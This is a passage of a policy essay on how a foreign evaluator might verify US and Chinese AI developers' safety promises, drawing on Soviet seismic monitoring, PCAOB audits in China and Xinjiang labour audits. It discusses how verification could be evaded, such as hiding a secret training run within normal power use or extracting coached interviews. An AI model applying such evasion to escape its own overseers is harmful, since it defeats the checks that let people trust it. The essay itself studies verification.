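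METR might promise never to report such a finding, but its American employees would still know about it, and the Commerce Department could subpoena them. Even a developer that has done nothing wrong might worry about this, since rented or second-hand chips can have a complicated history. It would prefer an evaluator from a third country, or one that saw only how heavily the chips had been used and not what kind they were. The latter could still notice unexplained computing time, but it would need a trusted measure of each chip's performance to convert that time into a number of operations.

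The two governments could solve this more cleanly than the companies could. Washington might agree not to use any information from the inspection to enforce export controls. That would be a considerable concession, since BIS tightened those controls in the same month that Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The Treasury, whose secretary described the outcome of those talks, was one of the two bodies that wrote the new rule on remote access (BIS, 2026). Officials who want to limit China's computing power might see an inspector in Hangzhou mainly as a way to find out how much China has.

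### Beijing's own tests

China can have its models tested without foreign evaluators. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. CAICT also runs voluntary tests and works with China's AI Industry Alliance to persuade companies to take part. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that in July 2025 CAICT released evaluations of 15 models from three companies. It found serious risks but mostly did not say which model each result came from.

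In July 2026 a research centre under China's industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts to build an AI safety benchmark. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, lists its six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The benchmark is to cover 31 risks in five categories and combine automated stress tests with human oversight. The centre argued that existing frameworks can't meet complex governance needs and that companies need a standard platform for compliance.

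The 31 risks may include weapons or loss of control, but neither appears in the six headings. The headings suit a regulator that wants reliable products and acceptable content more than a rival that fears a dangerous training run. Because a benchmark tests a finished model, it also would not help verify the promise about training runs.

State testing could make Beijing more or less willing to admit an outsider. Officials with their own benchmark can reply that Chinese models already pass Chinese tests. But Chinese developers are getting used to handing models to a tester, and CAICT or the new centre could be METR's partner under the law on foreign nonprofits. Cooperation in China seems to depend partly on keeping results anonymous. Anonymous results wouldn't work here, because an American developer needs to know which company kept its promise.

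Beijing tolerates a good deal of public criticism of Chinese models. Concordia AI publishes safety scores for 47 frontier models in Chinese and English "without apparent difficulty", according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models score best, and Chinese models generally score lower. However, all of these results come from models that anyone can test.

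### Thirty-one results from 857 releases

Chinese developers publish little about the safety of their models. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It found published safety results specific to the model for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent. Nine of those 31 had results available by launch. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models (China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026)).

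The count is good evidence about publishing habits, and the nine early results are its most informative part. A customer choosing a Chinese model on launch day would almost never have had a safety result to read. The count is much weaker evidence about testing, because companies could have run tests privately, as DeepSeek is known to have done.

The percentage also depends greatly on what is counted. A company may release the same model in several sizes and versions, and test only the largest. If 700 of the 857 releases were minor variants or early models that nobody would test separately, and all 31 results belonged to the remaining 157, the share would be about 20 percent. Anthropic counts companies instead of releases and reports that 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories, or 23 percent, had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. None had published results on chemical, biological,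 radiological or nuclear risks. SemiAnalysis gives no American figure counted in the same way, so its figure can't be used to measure how far behind Chinese companies are.

Whether a company would confide in an inspector matters more to an attestor than what the company tells the public. A company that tells the public nothing might still agree to an inspection, because a promise to reveal one word and keep the rest confidential suits a secretive company. But it could also be silent because it has done little testing and doesn't want anyone to know. The SemiAnalysis count can't distinguish general secrecy from a lack of testing.

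Records of actual access would be better evidence, but very few exist. No Chinese developer appears to have publicly given a foreign nonprofit access to an unreleased model, internal records or staff. The nearest cases are DeepSeek's commission to Concordia AI and Tencent's use of Fangcun AI and Alice to test Hy4 before release. But Concordia and Fangcun are rooted in Beijing, and Alice is a commercial firm. No American developer is known to have opened its records to a Chinese evaluator either.

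Z.ai seems to be one of the Chinese companies more likely to go first. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which an American nonprofit grades AI companies, rates it more transparent than its Chinese peers and credits it with building some safety research into its products. But Z.ai is also the company on the Entity List. METR could probably receive information from it, since that isn't an export to China, but a lawyer would have to review every tool or document METR brought along.

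### What might persuade each side

The most obvious commercial reason for a Chinese company to accept an inspector is to attract foreign customers. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes growing use of Chinese models worldwide, including in the United States. A German bank or a Brazilian hospital might pay more for a model that a known foreign evaluator had checked. This incentive is weak when people can download the weights for free. It would be stronger if Chinese developers kept their best models to themselves and sold access, as Anthropic thinks they have begun to do.

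American officials already test Chinese models without asking the developers. CAISI evaluated Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 and found that it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than comparable American models but was potentially harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. A developer that expects the US government to publish an evaluation of its model may want a second one from a body whose methods it has agreed to.

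Stock markets could add to the pressure. Z.ai and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and investors there could ask for an outside opinion on safety, as they do on accounts. Neither the exchange nor American regulators currently require one from an AI evaluator. Beijing let American audit inspectors work in 2022, after the United States threatened to remove Chinese companies from American exchanges. But the United States has less leverage over an AI company that has never sold shares there, and DeepSeek has not sold any to the public.

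Both incentives would favour a mild promise over a strict one. A customer wants to know that the model it is buying won't leak data or help a criminal. It doesn't much care whether an outsider reviewed the training plan of a model the company hasn't released. So commercial pressure might get an evaluator in to test a product without getting it access to the computing records.

Reciprocity is more relevant to those records. If METR were admitted to DeepSeek and Anthropic on the same terms, Chinese officials would get a report on an American company's compliance, which neither their regulators nor a customer could give them. If Washington had a 50 percent chance of agreeing to a shared evaluator and Beijing had a 40 percent chance, and they decided independently, the chance that both agreed would be 20 percent. If a firm American offer raised Beijing's chance to 70 percent, the chance that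 both agreed would rise to 35 percent. But an American president who made the first offer would be accused of opening the country's best laboratories to China.

Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, doubts that Beijing would take part. He thinks its interest in safeguards has largely been a way to blunt the American lead. He also mentions reports that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. If those reports are right, an evaluator with an employee's access to Anthropic might see work aimed at China. Washington would hardly let that evaluator go on to Hangzhou without conditions, and Chinese officials would wonder what it had agreed not to disclose.

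The American government is also becoming more protective of these models. On the day Commerce lifted its June order, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, Sobhan reports. Governments have accepted inspectors for nuclear material because they feared it, so the comparison can support inspection as well as secrecy. But they usually let inspectors see the material and not the bomb's design, and that line is much harder to draw inside an AI company.

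In a June 4 report that Goldstein discusses, Anthropic wrote that a meaningful slowdown would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and each verify that the others had stopped. But three weeks earlier, in its paper on competition with China, Anthropic had urged the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months and argued that safety talks have the best prospects when the American advantage is large. A Chinese official who read both could conclude that the company wants verification once China is safely behind. That is a poor basis for asking DeepSeek to disclose its internal records, even if Anthropic is right about the risks.

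How much permission an evaluator needs depends on which promise it is checking. For the biological weapons promise, METR could test the Chinese company's public service from California or Singapore. This would not normally require registration with the Chinese police or a data export assessment. A Singapore evaluator could test the American company's service the same way if it had no Chinese parent company. Either government could stop this testing, but neither would have to approve it first.

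To attest to training runs, the evaluator would need written consent from both governments. The least ambitious version would be a temporary activity in China, with Tsinghua as the partner, at one developer that had bought its chips openly. In America, METR would want a letter from the Commerce Department either confirming that the work needed no licence or granting one. The Chinese filing would expire within a year, so either side could let the arrangement lapse without expelling anyone.

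## What happened when private inspectors worked between rival states

A nonprofit seeking written consent from two rival governments has one encouraging precedent. In 1986, an American environmental group set up instruments near the Soviet Union's main nuclear test site with the Soviet leadership's approval and little help from Washington. Two later cases, both in China, are closer to AI evaluation because the inspectors wanted to read confidential files or question people who had reason to be afraid.

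### Seismometers beside a Soviet test site

On May 28, 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a New York nonprofit that opposed nuclear testing, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and three around the main American one, in Nevada. The Reagan administration was refusing to halt its tests, partly because it said nobody could verify a ban, according to the newspaper report *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*. NRDC hoped to remove that objection. Pairs of American scientists would take turns living near the Soviet site for a year, and the two sides would then decide whether to continue.

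Seismometers record the ground vibrations from an underground explosion. Stations in other countries could already detect large tests, but the vibrations from a small one fade into the background noise over long distances. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) describes plans to put sensitive instruments in boreholes 300 feet deep, where they would pick up explosions of only a few tons. The treaty limit at the time was 150 kilotons, tens of thousands of times more.

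The stations could also improve estimates of how large a test had been. Seismologists convert the magnitude $m$ of the vibrations into an explosive yield $Y$ with a formula of the form

$$m = a + b \log_{10} Y$$

where $a$ depends partly on how well the local rock carries vibrations. Suppose $b$ is 0.75, and an analyst who has never measured the rock uses a value of $a$ that is 0.3 too low. The estimated yield will then be too high by a factor of $10^{0.3/0.75}$, or about 2.5. A legal test of 100 kilotons would look like a violation of 250. Those numbers are only illustrative, but the United States did accuse the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. In a Russian history of the project, Amramina and Pilipenko, in *Советско-американский проект*, list the finding that these accusations were mistaken among the things that got the test talks moving. An inspector can be useful to an honest country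 by clearing it.

*A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, by Berger, Brune and colleagues, dates the first station to July 9, only six weeks after the signing. On the same day, the Soviet leadership formally backed the project. Its decision, *On building seismic stations* (1986), accepted a memo from senior officials, including the foreign and defence ministers, and instructed the Foreign Ministry to tell the Americans that the government supported the scientists' agreement. So the arrangement was private only on the American side. The Academy was itself a Soviet government body, as the Los Angeles Times article *3 Nuclear Monitoring Sites in U.S. Proposed for Soviets* notes.

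The American government was much less welcoming. When Soviet seismologists came in November to help choose station sites around the Nevada range, visa restrictions kept them from visiting any of the proposed sites. The administration would let them go only if they also watched an American nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, its device for measuring yields. The Soviet side replied that this was the wrong delegation for that. The Natural Resources Defense Council planned to build the stations anyway and send the data to a laboratory in San Diego. It reported public criticism from Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, and "quiet encouragement" from others in the executive branch.

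NRDC expected the project to cost $2.4 million in its first year, which made it the largest NRDC had ever undertaken. That is roughly $7 million in today's money, about what a dozen embedded AI evaluators might cost. The Soviet side built the permanent stations, and the instruments came from the United States.

The Soviet Union had unilaterally stopped testing, so for the first months there were no Soviet tests for the scientists to detect. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Test Monitor Finds Going Smooth in Soviet Union* still quotes one of them as pleased with the data. The project's early success showed that foreigners could work near the site and that their instruments were good, but not how the Soviet authorities would have treated them if they had recorded a forbidden test.

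NRDC credited the project with helping to bring about a House vote that August to cut off money for all but the smallest tests for a year, though Congress dropped the measure in October. In April 1988 the two private partners announced that they would jointly monitor chemical explosions of up to 15 tons of TNT in Nevada, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S., Soviet Scientists to Work Jointly at A-Test Site in Nevada*. By that summer the governments were preparing their own experiment, a joint measurement of a nuclear explosion. Soviet technicians were living at the American test site to prepare for it, and the United States conducted six other tests while they were there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*.

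The scientists probably sped up something that both governments had their own reasons to try. Reagan had invited Soviet experts to watch a test in April 1986, a month before NRDC signed anything, and the Soviet leadership already wanted a ban. Amramina and Pilipenko see the project as proof that scientists and nongovernmental organisations can achieve what politicians can't, which seems a little generous.

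### American inspectors and Chinese audit papers

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is also a nonprofit corporation, but Congress created it in 2002 and gave it legal powers. It inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Its staff pick a finished audit, read the auditor's working papers, and judge whether the evidence in them was good enough to support the auditor's opinion.

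China kept the PCAOB out for years, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) describes. In 2009 the Chinese securities regulator limited foreign access to audit documents, citing national security. By 2012 the United States and China were arguing over whether such documents were "state secrets", the subject of ChinaFile's *China Versus the SEC* (2012). The two countries signed a memorandum in 2013 and began a pilot inspection in 2016, but the PCAOB soon concluded that it was seeing too little, and the pilot stalled.

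In December 2020 Congress increased the penalty for refusing inspections by passing the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. A company would lose its listing on American exchanges if the PCAOB could not fully inspect its auditor for three years in a row. About 200 Chinese companies, worth about $1.3 trillion, were listed on those exchanges. If delisting had cost them even 5 percent of their value, they would have lost $65 billion, not counting the money they could no longer raise in New York.

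China signed a protocol on August 26, 2022, about 20 months after the law passed. PCAOB's *Fact Sheet* (2022) lists three terms. The PCAOB would choose, without consulting Chinese authorities, which firms and audits to inspect. It would see complete working papers and keep what it needed. It could also interview anyone who had worked on those audits.

The right to choose is very valuable to an inspector. Suppose 40 of the 200 companies had badly flawed audits. Eight audits picked at random would include at least one of the bad ones with a probability of

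$$1 - \frac{\binom{160}{8}}{\binom{200}{8}} \approx 0.84$$

If the Chinese authorities had picked the eight, the probability could have been zero.

The two governments never published the agreement's text, and they described it differently. According to the Chinese regulator, as reported in CGTN's *Chinese authorities sign agreement with U.S. on audit oversight* (2022), the two sides would coordinate inspection plans in advance, the Americans would get documents through the Chinese authorities, and Chinese officials would take part in interviews. The regulator also said the agreement gave both countries inspection rights. The American version allowed "view only" procedures for sensitive information. The ambiguity may have helped, because each government could present the deal at home as a success.

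The Americans say they got what they had asked for. From September to November 2022, more than 30 staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong, where China had wanted them to work. They inspected four audits at KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and four at PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. PCAOB (2022) reported that nothing was redacted and that China did not influence which audits were selected, which included those of large state-owned companies of a kind previously off limits. Orrick (2022), a law firm, adds that the inspectors could send documents to the United States and that the Chinese regulator arranged every interview they requested. If all 30 stayed throughout, the inspection took about 270 person-weeks, almost ten times what METR spent on its November assessment of Anthropic.

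PCAOB (2023) reported that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their work in all four of the audits it inspected at KPMG Huazhen and three of the four in Hong Kong. It said that first inspections in other countries had produced similar rates. These results are mildly reassuring about access, because a host that had hidden the worst files would probably have made its auditors look better. But eight audits are a small sample, and the inspectors had sought out risky ones.

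The published reports left out some criticisms. By law, the PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control private for a year while the firm fixes the problems, then publishes those about problems that remain. This lets a firm avoid embarrassment by fixing its problems, but gives it no say in what stays private. Anthropic, by contrast, chose what to remove from METR's report.

The PCAOB also fined three firms based in China and four people a total of $7.9 million in November 2023, according to its *All International Updates*. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025) reports that the PCAOB expelled a Hong Kong firm and its only partner in July 2025 over work that included audits of Luckin Coffee.

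The arrangement still stands in 2026, but in February the head of the American securities regulator said the PCAOB's new members would look into suspicions that China was gaming it (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). The PCAOB has also had large budget cuts, which Ellis (2026), in *When will the PCAOB publish another Canadian audit inspection report?*, links to its slow rate of publication. But in October its chairman spent four days in mainland China, where he watched his staff at work in Shanghai and met senior Chinese regulators (China Economic Review, 2026, *US top auditor visits China for inspections*). The inspectors, who had to work from Hong Kong in 2022, now work on the mainland as well.

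### Why labour auditors left Xinjiang

Millions of Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang, in north-west China, face serious human rights violations and a significant risk of forced labour, according to Human Rights Watch (2020). The Chinese government denies that there is any forced labour. Western brands that bought from the region hired outside auditors to check their suppliers.

Forced labour may not appear in payrolls or contracts, so a labour audit depends heavily on what workers say. *A Letter regarding Xinjiang from Adrian Zenz and Scott Nova* (2020) describes an audit that ignored this problem. WRAP, an American nonprofit that certifies factories, had certified one run by Hetian Taida. The Worker Rights Consortium, a labour rights group, asked how WRAP had made sure that the workers could speak freely. WRAP said that it had taken no special measures, and that concerns about a repressive environment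 were "misplaced" because the factory was not inside a detention facility.

If frightened workers in a bad factory give the same answers as free workers in a good one, and the documents look the same, both factories pass equally often. A buyer who pays for such an audit and gets a good report has learned nothing about whether the factory is good or bad.

In September 2020 Bureau Veritas of France, TÜV SÜD of Germany, RINA of Italy, and the American organisations Sumerra and WRAP said they would no longer inspect labour conditions in Xinjiang, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Auditors Say They No Longer Will Inspect Labor Conditions at Xinjiang Factories* (2020). Business Insider reported that only Bureau Veritas, TÜV SÜD and WRAP had previously carried out or commissioned audits there. The Trusted Professional, a publication for New York accountants, attributed the organisations' decision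 to a heavy police presence that made independent inspection nearly impossible, and said that the authorities had detained auditors. In October the Better Cotton Initiative, which promotes responsibly grown cotton, also ended all its work in the region.

Other firms said less. In 2021 the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre asked eight companies about their work in Xinjiang, including whether they used their own translators or state ones, and four responded (*Auditors answer questions on their approach in Xinjiang*). The large inspection companies had a commercial reason for caution, because China is one of their biggest markets and Chinese factories are their customers, as The Wire China's *Crisis of Confidence* (2022) explains. They also had a warning in 2021, when China forced the American labour auditor Verité to close there.

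By leaving Xinjiang, the auditors told buyers that a clean report from there would be worthless. A critical report on one factory couldn't have made this as clear, since labour audit reports are usually confidential. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social audit reforms and the labor rights ruse* argues that auditors should routinely announce what they can't detect, so that brands can no longer use them to avoid responsibility. But nothing suggests that the withdrawal made the authorities open the factories to anyone else.

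### What separated the cases

| | Seismic stations | Chinese audit papers | Xinjiang factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the inspectors examined | Vibrations in the ground | Accounting firms' working papers | Working conditions, mainly through interviews |
| How secret it was | Moderately: the size of tests, but not the design of the bombs | Very, by China's earlier account | Very: evidence of abuses that the government denied |
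| Who backed the inspectors | NRDC and the Soviet leadership | Congress, with a threat of delisting | The brands and suppliers that hired them |
| What the host gained | Support for a test ban, and an answer to accusations of cheating | Continued access to American investors | Export orders for the factories, but little for the authorities |
| Whether findings could come out | Yes, scientists published their work | Yes, except criticisms that firms fixed within a year | Rarely, because audit reports were confidential |

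What the host stood to gain explains inspectors' access better than secrecy alone does. Chinese officials had treated audit papers as a matter of national security for more than a decade, but they showed them unredacted once the consequences of refusing became serious enough. The clearest evidence comes from the seismic project, where two governments hosted the same instruments under the same agreement. The Soviet government wanted a test ban and approved the stations within six weeks, while the American government kept Soviet scientists away from the sites because it wanted to go on testing. The Soviet Union was the more secretive of the two, so it should have been the more reluctant if secrecy had been the deciding factor.

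None of these inspectors worked for both sides on equal terms. NRDC came closest, but it had its own position on nuclear testing, which the Soviet government shared. The PCAOB reports to Americans and protects American investors. A developer in Hangzhou could cite a precedent for China admitting American inspectors, but not for a neutral body inspecting both sides.

### How far AI resembles them

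The seismic stations worked so well because an explosion leaves a physical trace that reveals little about the bomb. A training run leaves traces too, mainly heat and electricity use, but they are far less informative. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each needing about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, draws 140 megawatts at full load. A secret run on 10,000 of those chips would account for 14 megawatts, which could easily pass for heavier customer use of the company's models. An evaluator with an electricity meter would know that the chips were busy, but not what they were computing. To find out, the evaluator would need the logs, which contain much of what the developer wants to hide, whereas seismologists never had to ask for anything so sensitive.

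Two rivals could get closer to the seismic case by choosing a promise that an instrument can check. If each agreed to leave a particular data centre idle for a month, a meter at the gate would verify most of it and reveal almost nothing else. The biological weapons promise has the same advantage. Under either promise, a developer still wouldn't know what its rival was doing in another building.

Audit papers look more like what an AI attestor would read, and the PCAOB's inspections suggest a way to combine a local evaluator with a foreign one. A Chinese accounting firm audits a Chinese company, and an American inspector then checks the accounting firm's work. For AI, Fangcun could inspect DeepSeek and record what it examined, and METR could read those working papers in Hong Kong, the most sensitive of them on a "view only" basis. METR would see fewer of DeepSeek's secrets than if it had inspected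 the company itself, and DeepSeek would deal mainly with people from its own country. A Chinese evaluator would need the same right to read METR's papers on Anthropic. The high rate of flawed audits in 2022 suggests that the first such check would find poor work on either side.

Every listed company has to file accounts, so the PCAOB knows which audits exist and can choose among all of them. An AI evaluator lacks this advantage because nobody has a complete list of training runs. Even a random choice from DeepSeek's own list would miss any run the company left off.

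The PCAOB was also backed by a threat to delist Chinese companies from American exchanges. It has said that it gained access only because of the leverage Congress created. It has an obvious interest in flattering Congress, but the timing supports the claim. This is good evidence for leaving verification to states, because the inspectors' nonprofit status seems to have done nothing to get them in. METR can't threaten to delist anyone, so it would have to rely on reciprocity. That would work only if a Chinese developer, and Beijing, valued an American rival's restraint more than their own freedom.

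The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, sent a delegation to Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou in July 2026 but could not get meetings with some of the leading Chinese technology companies. It had nothing to threaten them with and little to offer. Razdan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*, notes that the delegation arrived as the United States was accusing Moonshot AI of improperly using Anthropic's models. Wang (2026), in the Chinese commentary *The Uninvited Inspectors*, points out that the commission had urged tighter export controls the year before. METR might well get a better reception. Chinese caution in 2026 did not extend to every American inquiry, since the American audit chief was watching inspections in Shanghai less than three months after the delegation's visit.

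Factory inspections in Xinjiang are a poor comparison for an ordinary inspection of an AI company. Engineers at DeepSeek are well-paid specialists whom other companies would like to hire, and their employer may want the evaluator there. The cases are more alike if the state itself is breaking the promise. An engineer who knows about a secret military training run would then have much the same reason as a factory worker in Xinjiang to give the safe answer, and a foreign evaluator could collect fifteen reassuring but worthless interviews. The same could happen in the United States, where an engineer who disclosed a classified project might go to prison.

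An AI evaluator should therefore decide before it starts what would make it leave. It might leave if officials insisted on attending every interview, if the developer replaced the evaluator's translators with its own, or if anyone detained a member of its staff. It should give both developers this list in advance and promise to announce any departure and the reason for it. WRAP stopped offering audits in Xinjiang only after it had certified a factory there. If an AI evaluator also left only after issuing a certificate, a rival that had already held back a training run because of that certificate could not recover the lost time.
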